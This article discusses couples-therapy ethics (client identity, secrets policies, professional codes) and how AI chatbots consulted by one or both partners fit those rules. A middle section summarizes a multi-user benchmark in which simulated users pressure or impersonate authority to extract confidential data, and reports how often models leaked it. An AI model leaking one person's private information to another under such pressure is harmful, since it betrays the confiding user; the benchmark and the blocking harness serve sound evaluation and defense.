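# Couples Therapy Ethics and AI That Serves Two People in Conflict

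## Couples therapy and the ways two partners use AI

Couples therapy is psychotherapy for two partners together, married or not. They often come because they keep having the same fight or because one of them is thinking of leaving. The therapist works for two people whose interests can conflict, and the profession has written rules for that situation. People now take the same disputes to general-purpose AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot may get one partner's version of the fight, both versions, or each version in confidence. Therapists wrote their rules for themselves, and it is an open question how many of those rules can govern a chatbot in the same position.

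### What a couples therapist does

Couples therapy takes place mostly in joint sessions, in person or by video. The therapist watches the partners talk, interrupts when they fall into a familiar pattern, and has them try another way. Many therapists also see each partner alone occasionally. A common opening is one joint session, then an individual session with each partner, then a joint session in which the therapist gives both of them an outside view of the problem. Therapists hold individual sessions because people speak more freely about an affair, or about being afraid at home, when their partner isn't listening. These private disclosures are also why individual sessions cause so much ethical trouble.

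Many couples come to therapy to repair the relationship, while others have already decided to separate and want help doing it decently. Sometimes one partner wants to save the marriage and the other is leaning toward leaving. Some therapists offer such couples discernment counseling, a short format meant only to help them decide which way to go. The therapist doesn't make the decision for them. Under the *Code of Ethics* (2025) of the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists (CAMFT), therapists advise clients, when clinically appropriate, that the choice to separate or divorce is the clients' own responsibility.

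Other professionals also deal with couples in conflict, but their jobs differ. Suppose one partner has a job offer in another city and the other refuses to move. An individual therapist whose client is the partner with the offer helps that person work out what they want, and hears about the other partner only from that client. A couples therapist sees both partners together and takes as much interest in how they fight about the move as in the move itself, including who goes quiet, who threatens to leave, and which older grievance keeps coming back.

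A mediator also works with both partners, but has the narrower job of helping them agree on terms, such as who moves when and who pays the rent on the old apartment. Mediators don't treat anyone or impose a result. When talks stall, a mediator may meet with one partner in a private session called a caucus. A lawyer ordinarily represents only one partner. If the couple divorces over the job, the lawyer for the partner who is leaving tries to get that partner a good outcome within the law and keeps that partner's confidences from the other side.

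Professionals try to keep these roles separate. CAMFT expects a therapist who takes on other work, such as evaluating parents in a custody case, to act solely in that role and to explain, where necessary, how it differs from therapy. But a chatbot user can ask for comfort, a draft separation agreement, and the best arguments against their partner in one conversation, and there may be no sign of when the system shifts from something like a therapist's job to something like a lawyer's.

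### Codes of ethics

A professional code of ethics is a set of rules that an association adopts for its members, usually with a committee that hears complaints. Codes tend to mix two kinds of text, which *The relationship of foundational ethical principles to enforceable standards* (2026) describes in the psychologists' code as minimal standards of conduct and the profession's highest ideals. A therapist can be disciplined for breaking a standard, but generally not for falling short of an ideal.

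Three American codes matter most for couples work. The American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy (AAMFT) *Code of Ethics* took effect on January 1, 2026. It has a short list of "aspirational" core values, followed by ethical standards that members must follow and that the association uses to decide complaints. The code binds all members and applicants for membership, and not knowing a standard is no defense. Accused members are presumed innocent until proven guilty, but the ethics committee finishes its investigation even if they resign. Where the code is stricter than the law, members must follow the code.

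The CAMFT code works much the same way for therapists in California. Its current version took effect on December 6, 2025, when the association's board expanded a section on telehealth to cover technology and AI. Both codes bind the associations' members. A company that offers couples a chatbot is not a member, so it can adopt these rules but has no duty to follow them.

The American Psychological Association (APA) covers psychologists of every kind, including those who never see a couple, and its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) has one standard on therapy with couples or families. APA has been revising this code. The December 2024 draft (APA, 2024) includes a section on technology, one of six that apply to all psychologists. Public comment closed in March 2025. That August, the Ethics Code Task Force (2025), which is in charge of the revision, reported that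 it had received more than 2,650 comments. It expected to finish reviewing them by early 2026 and then release a new draft for another round of comment.

That second round doesn't seem to have happened yet. APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, the program for its August 2026 convention, lists task force members discussing the "current draft" and the comments from the round that ended in March 2025. In October, APA (2026) was inviting comments on a resolution about child maltreatment, but its comment portal listed no ethics-code draft. So the version that took effect in January 2017 still appears to apply to psychologists.

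### How many people ask AI about their relationships

Nobody has a reliable count of how many couples use AI. The most useful survey is *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina. From May 18 to 22, 2026, the researchers used the polling firm YouGov to find American adults who use chatbots at least occasionally, then asked them about seven social or emotional purposes, including advice on personal matters, company when lonely, and romantic chat. They found that 27% of adult internet users had used AI for at least one of the seven in the past six months. *사람보다 네가 더 좋아…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, by the Korean reporter 김 (2026), puts the number of adults interviewed at about 4,000. The detailed results come from a sample of 1,000 that the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) describes as representative of such users.

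The 27% includes people who used a chatbot to amuse themselves, for example by asking for limericks. Amusement is by far the most common of the seven purposes, at 66%. 김 overstates the finding by reporting 27% as the share of people who bring personal, emotional or social questions to a chatbot.

Of the people in the 27%, 29% said they had used AI to talk about problems in their personal relationships, or about 8% of American adults who use the internet. Another question found that 38% had asked for advice on personal matters, which include friendships and life choices as well as relationships. That is about 10% of online adults. Both figures are only rough guides to how many people have discussed a spouse or partner with AI. "Personal relationships" presumably includes family and friends, so the share should be lower. Yet 38% of the same users rated their chatbot very or moderately helpful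 for talking about romantic or sexual problems, which is more than the 29% who said they had talked to it about relationship problems of any kind. Some of them were perhaps rating help they could imagine getting.

Pew Research Center (2026) got a similar result with a different question. In its survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted from February 17 to 23, 2026, one in ten said they use chatbots for emotional support. The question wasn't specifically about relationships, but people whose relationships are going badly are obvious candidates for that kind of support.

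The other kind of evidence comes from usage. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a November 29 *New York Times* report on an internal document that an OpenAI employee gave the newspaper. According to the summary, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. That is roughly 7% of all conversations, a very large number for a product of this size. But the figure counts conversations, and a few people have a great many of them. The *Times* followed one heavy user, a hedge-fund worker in his late twenties who has chatbots polish his dating profile, decode messages from dates and analyze transcripts of the dates themselves. "Interpersonal problems" could also include problems outside a couple, such as conflicts with bosses or mothers-in-law.

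Younger people may rely on AI more. 김 also reports a survey by the Korean recruitment service Catch, which asked 1,110 Generation Z job seekers whom they turn to first with a worry. Friends came first at 31% and generative AI second at 26%, twice the 13% who named their romantic partner. Job seekers on one country's recruitment platform don't represent the general public, and many of them may not have had a partner.

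American figures suggest that fewer than a tenth of adults have taken a relationship problem to a chatbot. The number of people affected is larger, because each user who asks about a partner involves someone who took no part in the chat. Some of these couples are also in therapy. *Generative AI as a Relational Bridge in Couples Counseling* (2026) describes partners increasingly turning to AI for advice and support before or between sessions, though its abstract gives no numbers.

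### Four arrangements

None of these figures distinguishes a person who asks alone from two partners who ask together, and that difference matters a great deal for the ethics. A couple can use an AI system in four basic ways.

| Arrangement | Who gives information | Who sees the output | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solo use:** one partner consults an AI alone | That partner, who also describes the other | That partner, and anyone they show it to | That partner |
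| **Shared conversation:** both partners talk to one AI together | Both, each in view of the other | Both | Depends on the product: either partner, or only the one whose account holds the conversation |
| **Private channels:** each partner talks to the same AI separately | Each partner, out of the other's sight | Each sees their own channel, plus whatever the system passes on from the other | Each partner, in their own channel only |
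| **Shared account:** both partners use one login, usually at different times | Whichever partner is typing | Either partner, who can also open the other's old conversations | Either partner, including what the other wrote |

"Delete" in the table means removing a conversation from the partners' view. The company that runs the system may keep a copy for longer.

In most of the published stories, one partner uses AI alone. One respondent in the Elon survey argues with a boyfriend about how often they should have sex and describes it all to ChatGPT, but never mentions it to friends. The boyfriend might be called the absent partner, because the conversation is about him but he has no part in it. He may not know it exists, and he can't correct or delete it. It may still include his own words, since a user can paste in a whole thread of text messages, much as the hedge-fund worker uploads transcripts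 of his dates.

People sometimes find out that their partner has been using AI alone. In The Irish Times' advice column *It's like my husband has got himself an AI therapist* (2026), a reader complains that "there's no longer just two of us in this relationship" and feels judged by the AI. The Hungarian journalist Szabó (2026) describes partners who bring the output into arguments, announcing that according to ChatGPT the other one is insecure. Couples therapists there report that one person, jealous of ChatGPT, is considering divorce over it. These anecdotes show that the output sometimes reaches the other partner, but they come from an advice page and consulting rooms, which attract unhappy cases, so they can't show how often solo use goes wrong.

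A shared conversation is the use of AI most like a joint therapy session. The partners may sit at one screen or join a group chat from separate accounts. Each knows what the other has told the system and can object immediately. Unlike most joint sessions, a shared conversation leaves a word-for-word transcript, which either partner can copy and keep even if the other later deletes the original.

Giving each partner a private channel to the AI resembles a mediator holding private caucuses with both parties at once. Much depends on how the system uses information from one channel when it writes in the other. It might pass on nothing, or only what a partner has cleared for release. It might also let what one partner shared shape its advice to the other without quoting it, which would be much harder for either of them to notice. Deleting a message afterwards doesn't undo advice the system has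 already based on it.

A couple may share an AI account without ever meaning to consult it together. They have one subscription, perhaps because it's cheaper, which one partner uses for recipes and the other for doubts about the marriage. Either can read the whole history. Some chatbots also store details from past conversations and use them in later ones, so something one partner typed on Monday can appear in an answer to the other on Thursday, even if the other never opened the history.

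Couples can move from one arrangement to another. A partner who has been asking an AI for advice alone for weeks may show the other what it said, and from then on both of them type into a conversation that already contains weeks of one side's account. A therapist who starts with one client and then brings in the partner has to consider the conflict this may create, and under the CAMFT code documents the change in who is receiving treatment. When a couple starts sharing an AI conversation, quite possibly nobody notices the change.

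A couples therapist has to settle three questions that also come up, in some form, in all four arrangements. The first, about the client, is whether the therapist or AI system is there to serve the interests of one partner, both partners, or the relationship. The second, about secrets, is what may happen to information that one partner gives when the other isn't there. The third, about neutrality, is what it takes not to side with either partner on the matters they are fighting about.

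## Who the client is

Who a couples therapist is working for matters a great deal when the partners want different things from therapy. Many couples arrive with one partner wanting to leave and the other wanting to repair the relationship. In *Emotion Access and Navigation in Chinese Couples*, therapists describe partners who fight for a long time and come in only once one of them wants out and the other doesn't. In *Is It Safe Enough?*, a study of couple therapists, a therapist called Nora recalls a first session with a man who was very keen to repair things and a woman who was leaning out of the relationship. Therapists have variously argued that the client is the relationship, each of the two partners, or one partner with the other there to help.

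### The relationship, each partner, or one patient

*Couples therapy an overview* (2025) describes the relationship, rather than either spouse, as the patient. This view has practical appeal because two reasonably healthy people can have a terrible marriage, and a therapist who looks for the sick one will miss the problem. If Nora takes this view, she will treat the woman's doubts as part of the couple's problem and work on them along with everything else.

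One argument for giving the relationship weight is that the partners have made promises to each other. Doherty says in *Keeping or Ending Commitments* that therapists have barely begun to take the ethics of commitment seriously. Someone who makes a permanent commitment takes on obligations with no end date and often has to sacrifice immediate needs, while the other person makes life plans that rely on it. A therapist who asks the woman only what she wants will miss any obligations she may have to her partner. But a promise is something one person owes another, so Nora can take it seriously without treating the relationship as a client.

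A relationship can't tell a therapist what it wants, so a therapist who treats it as the client has to decide what is good for it. If that means keeping the relationship alive, the therapist is on the side of the man who wants repair before anyone has spoken. A defender could reply that the therapist treats the way two people deal with each other, which continues after a divorce if they have children. A decent separation would then count as a success. This version is easier to defend, but it no longer gives Nora a reason to prefer repair.

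Other therapists see two clients who happen to be in a relationship. *How can we truly help clients in a relationship* (Counseling Today, 2019) uses "clients in the relationship" instead of "the couple". *Caught in the Middle* (Koocher and Keith-Spiegel, 2016) identifies the therapist's "non-exclusive obligations to more than one person" as the central ethical difficulty of such work. On this view, Nora would owe the woman help in working out whether to go, and the man help in saying what he wants and perhaps in bearing the answer.

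These duties can conflict. In *Ethical and Legal Considerations in Marital and Family Therapy* (1982), the psychologist Gayla Margolin wrote that a step that serves one family member may harm another. She considered making the therapist an advocate for the family as a whole rather than an agent of any one member. This works for much of ordinary therapy but fails when, for example, one member is abusing another and the therapist has to protect the person being abused. Secrets can also make the two duties conflict. In a case CAMFT has published, a husband won't tell his wife about an affair, and the therapist has little choice but to refer the couple elsewhere.

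In less extreme cases, someone has to judge whose interest counts for more. Under the Canadian psychologists' code, psychologists should consider the "degree and moral legitimacy of conflicting interests". Chang and Freeman-Cruz, in Bisson, Sinclair and Djuraskovic's *Ethics in Action*, apply this to a partner who wants to end a relationship against the other's wishes. The practical task is to find a goal both partners can share, but Chang and Freeman-Cruz think judging moral legitimacy is much harder. Chang has seen many couples in which an unfaithful but regretful spouse wants to keep a marriage that the hurt partner can't forgive. A therapist who believes marriage is sacred may judge that case differently from one who thinks some betrayals end a marriage. Chang and Freeman-Cruz ask therapists to examine such beliefs and avoid imposing them. This is good advice, but it doesn't resolve the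 conflict between the partners.

A therapist can avoid having two equal clients by treating only one. The other partner then attends as a collateral, someone who helps with another person's treatment. The Therapist's *Confidentiality and Privilege Group Conjoint Family and Collateral Therapy Issues* (2009) lists this separately from conjoint therapy, in which both partners are treated together. If the man in Nora's office were her only patient, say for depression, her main concern about a separation would be how it might affect him. The woman's reasons for leaving would matter mainly as information for his treatment.

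Treating one partner as the client and the other as a helper makes the therapist's loyalty clear, but it has risks. Family therapists use "identified patient" for the family member whose symptoms everyone treats as the problem. *Men in marital therapy* warns that when the wife is the identified patient, a therapist who naively takes her into individual therapy forms a "therapy triangle", in which intimacy and energy go into her relationship with the therapist. The helping partner, who sits in the same room and answers the same sort of questions, could also easily believe that the therapist is looking after them both.

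None of the three answers removes the conflict. Sider and Clements (1982), in *Family or individual therapy*, looked at the ethics of choosing between treating a person and treating a couple or family. They argued that the core of the problem is that these levels depend on each other and are also in "irreducible conflict". So a therapist can't assume that helping the marriage will help both spouses, or that helping one spouse will help the marriage. *The ethics of therapeutic modality choice* (1984) adds that psychiatrists usually choose a type of therapy on empirical and theoretical grounds, though every such choice also involves values. If the woman had gone to an individual therapist before the man booked a joint session, that therapist would have responded to her doubts differently.

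*Couple therapy in the 2020s* reports that schools of therapy agree almost completely on what the ethical issues are, and give mostly similar answers on who the client is and how to respond when one partner wants to leave. The therapists in *Is It Safe Enough?* were more divided over whether to hold joint sessions in that situation, and several thought them inappropriate. Most of those in the focus groups said the situation was rarely that clear, because people are often very ambivalent, and several saw this as a good time to help a couple decide what to do. Wanting to stay can be just as ambiguous. A therapist from Taiwan in *Emotion Access and Navigation in Chinese Couples* describes partners who avoid divorce because they share property or a business, though they have little attachment left. That therapist spends the first sessions clarifying goals and telling the couple what therapy can't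 achieve.

### What the codes require

The first standard of the AAMFT code opens by requiring therapists to advance the welfare of families and individuals, and to make reasonable efforts to balance conflicting goals within the family. It gives no method for finding that balance. A couple who disagree about how often to visit the husband's mother might find a compromise. If they disagree about whether to be married, a trial separation may delay the decision, but eventually they will either stay married or divorce.

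Under Standard 1.7, clients make their own decisions about divorce, separation and similar matters, and the therapist tells them clearly that the responsibility is theirs. The CAMFT counterpart applies only "when clinically appropriate". Both rules allow the therapist to help clients understand the consequences. Nora could talk with the woman about what leaving would mean for the children, and with the man about what staying would require of him.

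Rule 1.7 is worded even-handedly, but in practice it favors the partner who wants to leave. It gives the decision to the clients, and a couple can stay together only if both partners agree to, so when they disagree, the one who wants to leave can go. The rule also protects the other partner from a therapist who has privately concluded that the marriage is hopeless.

Other standards require the therapist to say who the client is. Under 3.9 of the CAMFT code, a therapist who treats a family considers the conflict that may arise between the family unit and each member. At the start and throughout treatment, the therapist also clarifies "which person or persons are clients/patients" and what relationship the therapist will have with everyone taking part. Standard 10.02 of APA's current code similarly requires a psychologist who agrees to see several related people to take reasonable steps at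 the outset to clarify which of them are clients and what the psychologist's role toward each will be. If the roles later threaten to conflict, as when a family therapist may have to testify for one spouse in a divorce, the psychologist clarifies and changes them or withdraws.

Both standards define clients as people. A therapist can treat the relationship as the patient to decide what to pay attention to, but when telling the couple who the client is under these codes, the therapist has to name one or both of them.

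People who arrange or pay for therapy complicate this further. Under AAMFT's standard 1.12, a therapist who provides services at a third party's request clarifies the relationship with each party from the start. APA's December 2024 draft distinguishes three roles. A "client" both contracts for a service and receives it, a "third-party client" contracts for it without receiving it, and a "recipient" receives it without having contracted for it. The draft's examples of third-party clients are institutions such as schools and courts, but the distinction is useful for couples too. Paying for his wife's therapy does not entitle a husband to a say in its goals, and ideally the same would be true of paying for the chatbot.

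### When individual therapy becomes couples therapy

The client can change without anyone deciding that it should. *Marital Therapy Vignette* (Griffin, 2012), a set of cases by a CAMFT staff attorney, describes a therapist, Rose, who sees Jonathan every week for about six months. During that time his wife, Sue, agrees to join some sessions to help him with his individual issues. The sessions go well, and Jonathan persuades her to start marital therapy with Rose. Rose keeps her notes on both the individual and marital therapy in a single record, partly to simplify the paperwork.

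Sue began as a collateral and became a client. Rose has spent six months hearing about the marriage from Jonathan, and presumably likes him and wants him to do well. Habits from individual work can make this worse. Psychotherapy Networker's *Bad Couples Therapy* warns that the skills a therapist uses to bond with one client can backfire within seconds once a spouse is in the room. CAMFT's 3.10 doesn't forbid the change, but it has therapists who treat the same people individually and as a couple, at once or in sequence, consider such conflicts and take reasonable care to avoid or minimize them. Under 3.12, therapists document a change in the unit they are treating. Rose's single file makes it hard to see when that change happened, and it mixes what Jonathan said as her only client with what he and Sue said as a couple.

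The reverse also happens. In another of Griffin's cases, Aaron announces in the third marital session that the marriage can't be saved, offers to pay for his wife Mary to continue alone with the same therapist, and leaves twenty minutes early. If the therapist agrees, Mary can keep working with someone she knows. But the therapist still knows what Aaron said as a client, and will have a hard time going back to treating both if Aaron changes his mind. In a third case, David treats a fifteen-year-old for almost eighteen months, then meets with her parents about co-parenting. Those meetings turn into nearly a year of marital therapy, after which the parents want him to treat their daughter again.

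Therapists have reasons to accept some mixing of individual and couple therapy. *Helping Two I’s and a We* argues that couple therapy sometimes needs individual sessions alongside it, for instance when one partner has long-standing emotional difficulties. If that work happens in joint sessions, the other partner may lose patience and the one who needs it may feel blamed. The sensible reading of 3.9, 3.10 and 3.12 together is that a therapist may change who the client is, as long as everyone concerned knows and the record shows it.

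### One user by default

When someone asks a chatbot about their marriage, nobody clarifies who the client is, but the way developers train chatbots mostly settles it. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace what they call the single-user assumption through the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

A training conversation normally has one role for the system's instructions, one for the user and one for the assistant. If two people take part, the software usually puts both into the user role, with a name in front of each message. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, one per conversation. In a later stage, they often collect judgments on which of two answers is better and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score each answer. If x is the conversation, y⁺ the preferred answer and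 y⁻ the rejected one, this training widens the gap r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻), where r is the score. Because each answer gets only one score, the score can't record that an answer was better for the wife and worse for the husband.

Yang and colleagues borrow the word "principal" from economics to mean a person on whose behalf someone else acts. They say today's systems serve one principal and treat anyone else in the conversation as a source of information. This resembles therapy in which one partner is the patient and the other is a collateral, except that with a chatbot, whoever happens to be typing takes the patient's role.

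They propose a more general model. Suppose the system can take various actions, such as giving a certain reply or disclosing a certain fact. Call an action a, and let U₁(a), U₂(a) and so on stand for how good it is for each user, counting the user's task, privacy and preferences. Each user also has a weight, w₁, w₂ and so on, that someone sets from outside. The system should then choose the permitted action that makes this sum largest:

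w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + …

Two kinds of rule determine which actions are permitted. A precedence rule forbids satisfying a lower-ranked user's request at the expense of a higher-ranked user's conflicting request. An access rule allows only people authorized by a stated policy to see private information. No gain in the sum can justify breaking either rule.

### How well models serve several people

Yang and colleagues turned special cases of this model into a test called Muses-Bench and ran 26 language models through its three office scenarios, which use simulated employees. In the first, the language model must decide which requests to follow, given everyone's rank and the company's overall goal, and then carry them out. For example, a chief executive might tell it to halt a project while an engineer asks it to continue and post updates on a personal blog. In the second, it guards confidential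 data such as salaries. It should answer an authorized human-resources director and refuse others, some of whom pretend to have permission or apply pressure. In the third, it must find a meeting time that every required person can make, often by asking for information they haven't yet given.

The table gives scores out of 100 for seven of the models. "Privacy" measures whether the model withheld data from people who shouldn't have it, and "service" measures whether it helped those who should.

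| Model | Selecting requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Service | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 | 82.6 |
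| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

The best recent models are good at sorting out an office hierarchy but less good at keeping information apart while staying useful. GPT-5.2 never leaked anything, but it failed to serve more than half of the authorized requests properly. Its privacy score held steady as the conversation went on, while most models' scores fell. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dropped from 98.6 to 77.8 between its first and last replies and leaked something in 36% of its conversations. Ten rounds is very short next to months of talk about a marriage, although most spouses presumably don't attack the system as persistently as these simulated employees did.

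A follow-up experiment by Yang and colleagues may be more relevant to couples than the main scores. They reran the meeting task with the same participants and constraints, but had a single organizer speak for everyone. Success rose by 15 to 32 points in all four models they tested. Much of the difficulty therefore came from dealing with several people who each speak for themselves, as partners ordinarily do in a joint session.

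The benchmark's first scenario also gives every employee an authority level from 1 to 10, so there is a correct answer about whose instruction wins, which a couple's conflict lacks. Yang and colleagues warn that without an explicit rule for conflicts, a model may favor assertive wording or whichever account dominates the conversation. They didn't test this on couples, but one result makes it plausible. When they gave junior employees the highest authority and told the models to ignore job titles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, apparently because it still gave some weight to seniority. The other three models in that experiment were unaffected.

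*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) moves much of the work out of the model. Ordinary software decides who may see what, a separate run of the model writes to each user, and a final check blocks any reply that contains forbidden information. In the Muses-Bench scenario about confidential data, this preserved privacy against every type of attack and made the models more useful to authorized users. A similar system could keep two partners' private conversations separate, but it wouldn't settle whose wishes come first. It also weights users by rank, and the core goals of the highest-ranked users are binding. If two partners have equal rank, both partners' core goals are binding even when no outcome can satisfy both, as when a woman's core goal is to be divorced by June and her husband's is to stay married to her.

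The meeting scenario uses equal weights, which might also seem the obvious choice for a couple. They work in the scenario because the meeting takes place only at a time everyone can make. Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining people's preferences to future work.

### Adding up a separation

Suppose a system applies the formula anyway to a marriage in which partner A leans toward leaving and partner B wants to stay. Suppose also that we could put a number on how good each outcome would be for each partner.

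| | Separate | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Partner A | 8 | 3 |
| Partner B | 5 | 8 |
| **Sum for the two partners** | **13** | **11** |
| The relationship, as a third client | 0 | 8 |
| **Sum with the relationship included** | **13** | **19** |

If the two partners are weighted equally, separating scores 13 and staying scores 11. If the relationship counts as a third client, and separation is worth nothing to it, staying scores 19 and separating scores 13. The partners feel the same in both cases, so the result changes only because of who counts as the client.

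If each partner has a weight of 1, giving the relationship any weight above one quarter reverses the result, because staying then scores 11 + 8r, where r is the relationship's weight, and this exceeds 13. Giving the relationship a weight of 1 has the same effect on this choice as counting B nearly four times. B gains 3 points from staying and A loses 5, so B would need a weight of 11/3 to produce the same margin of 6. A therapist who works for the relationship, and takes its survival to be its good, is in effect working mostly for B.

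The third row may also count the marriage twice, since B's 8 for staying presumably already includes how much B values the marriage, and A's 3 includes whatever A still values in it. Someone who believes in working for the relationship could answer that the 0 is unfair, because a couple can separate well and keep raising children together. If a good separation is worth 6 to the relationship, both totals are 19. The verdict therefore depends on a number that neither partner supplied and that a therapist or developer would have to make up.

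The partners' own numbers are hardly more reliable. Nobody knows whether A's 8 means as much as B's 8. If B speaks more forcefully and the system doubles B's numbers to 10 and 16, staying wins by 19 to 18, even though nothing in the relationship has changed. Such a system would reward the partner who was better at sounding desperate. When A consults a chatbot alone, A has to guess B's numbers.

Even if all the numbers were right, a therapist following Standard 1.7 would not decide by adding them up. If staying were worth 12 to B, the partners' interests alone would favor staying by 15 to 13, but A would still be entitled to leave. A sum can justify imposing a loss on one person because another gains more, and a therapist has no authority to impose such a loss. Likewise, the total in the original example favors separation, but that doesn't entitle a therapist to tell B that the marriage ought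 to end.

The formula can accommodate this if a designer treats 1.7 as one of the hard rules and removes "tell them to separate" and "tell them to stay" from the permitted actions. The system could still compare the remaining replies, such as asking A what would have to change or helping B understand what a separation would involve. This seems a better translation of the therapists' rule than any choice of weights, but it isn't complete. A system can push people toward divorce through the questions it asks, without recommending it. And advice to someone in danger at home raises issues that a rule about leaving decisions to clients can't settle.

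### People who are not principals

AI developers have also written rules about whom a system serves. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the companies that build products on Claude, and users. Other people may take part in a conversation without being principals, such as the person on the other side when Claude translates for a user. Claude should care about these people's wellbeing, but it should treat their instructions as information and has no duty to obey them. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing their interests. The constitution also allows for several users in one conversation, with authority over different matters, much as in an organization.

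OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, gives OpenAI's instructions the most authority, followed by those from developers who build on its models, then those from users. Quoted text and attached files have no authority by default. So if A pastes in a message in which B writes "tell her to call me," the model should treat those words as information rather than an instruction. The Model Spec is also meant to prevent serious harm to people other than the user.

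When partner A consults an AI alone, both documents broadly suggest that A is the principal and that the AI owes partner B honesty and some consideration but doesn't represent B. An individual therapist has a similar relationship to a client's spouse. In couples therapy, however, both partners can be clients under 3.9 and 10.02, with an equal claim on the therapist's help.

When partners talk to the system together, both are users. Dividing authority by subject may work for colleagues, with one in charge of the design and the other in charge of the budget, but neither partner has authority over the marriage. The system may also be unable to tell that two people are using it. If A hands B the phone halfway through a conversation, B's messages arrive in the same user role as A's, and unless someone mentions the switch, the model may interpret them as A changing their mind.

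## Secrets one partner tells

Suppose a couple comes to therapy because they have grown distant. In his individual session, the husband tells the therapist that he has been sleeping with a colleague for four months and asks the therapist not to tell his wife. Both partners are clients. He has a claim to confidentiality, and she is about to spend months working on their marriage without knowing one of the main facts about it.

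### Permission in advance

Standard 2.2 of the AAMFT code forbids a therapist to reveal one partner's confidences to the other without prior written permission from the partner who confided them. If a husband tells the therapist a secret, the therapist needs the husband's written permission to tell the wife, even if the therapist believes she deserves to know or the husband nodded in agreement in the first session.

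CAMFT has no separate rule about secrets between partners. Its members may not disclose a client's confidences "to anyone" without written authorization, with some legal exceptions, and on a plain reading "anyone" includes a spouse. When someone requests information about a couple's treatment, both partners must sign an authorization before the therapist releases anything either of them said.

Therapists usually deal with the problem through a secrets policy, a stated rule on what happens to information one partner gives privately. Under a no-secrets policy, the therapist may share with one partner what the other said alone. If both partners sign the policy at the start, the signed form is the prior written permission that 2.2 requires. A therapist who announces the policy without collecting signatures can't rely on it.

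This kind of permission is a little weak. The husband signs in the first session with his wife next to him, before he has told the therapist anything, and refusing would look suspicious. Baucom, Gordon and colleagues (2006), in *Treating Affair Couples*, suggest a partial remedy. Before the individual sessions, the therapist tells both partners that what they say alone may need to come up in a joint session, but that the therapist will always discuss how and when with that person first. The husband still can't veto the disclosure, but it won't take him by surprise in front of his wife.

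### Types of secrets policy

*Treating Infidelity* (Snyder and Doss, 2005) lists four approaches to secrets that the psychologist Michael Gottlieb identified. A therapist can keep everything a partner says in private confidential, keep none of it confidential, keep only certain personal matters private, or keep a secret temporarily on the understanding that it will be disclosed later. Many therapists prefer a fifth approach, professional judgment, and decide case by case.

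| Policy | What the partners agree to | What the therapist can do about the affair |
|---|---|---|
| Individual confidentiality | The therapist keeps what each partner says alone | Urge the husband to tell his wife, but not tell her |
| No secrets | The therapist may share what either partner says alone, and both should expect it | Insist that the husband tell her, or tell her directly |
| Personal privacy | The therapist keeps agreed kinds of information | Depends on whether the agreement covers affairs |
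| Temporary confidentiality | The therapist keeps a secret for a limited time | Help the husband tell her by a set date |
| Professional judgment | The therapist decides what to share | Any of the above, depending on the circumstances |

The policies differ less in practice than in the table. According to Snyder and Doss, one common policy makes anything a partner says privately part of the couple's therapy and lets the therapist decide whether to disclose it. A form with that policy gives the therapist the same permission whether it is headed "no secrets" or "professional judgment", but the heading changes how clients expect the therapist to use that permission.

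Snyder and Doss report broad agreement in the literature that the worst position is to have no policy on secrets, and 2.2 shows why. The husband has given no permission, so the therapist can't tell his wife. If he won't tell her either, the therapist has to keep the secret or stop seeing them together. The therapist in CAMFT's published case had to refer the couple elsewhere.

### What happens to the affair

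Under individual confidentiality, the therapist promises the husband not to tell his wife about the affair. He and the therapist can discuss whether he means to end it and why he doesn't want her to know. The therapist can encourage him to tell her and offer to help him prepare. If he declines, the therapist either withdraws or continues the joint sessions, which means listening to the wife ask why he is so distant and helping her look for the answer in, say, how they divide the housework.

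Snyder and Doss expect most couple therapists to find it problematic, if not untenable, to keep an ongoing affair secret. But some therapists keep individual sessions confidential as far as the law allows. Snyder and Doss give the example of Don-David Lusterman. When a client is having an affair, he sees that client alone and starts joint sessions only after the client has arranged a moratorium on the affair.

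Under a no-secrets policy, the therapist reminds the husband of what he signed and says that the affair has to be discussed in the joint sessions. He can tell his wife himself, or first use a few individual sessions to work out how, with a deadline. If he refuses, Snyder and Doss describe two options. The therapist can tell her, in a joint session or, if he won't attend, with her alone. Or the therapist can end the joint therapy, and the husband then has to tell his wife that he has decided to stop. If he won't, the therapist says in a joint session that the husband isn't committed enough to continue, without saying why.

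Ending therapy this way respects the confidence but may still give away the secret. The wife knows that the therapist saw her husband alone last week. The therapist is now stopping and has blamed his lack of commitment, so an affair is one of the first explanations likely to occur to her. If the therapist warned them at the outset that hidden affairs are a reason to stop, the explanation will be nearly obvious. A vaguer statement, such as that joint therapy isn't suitable at the moment, reveals less, because therapists also stop for other reasons. The therapist should tell the husband about this risk before he chooses.

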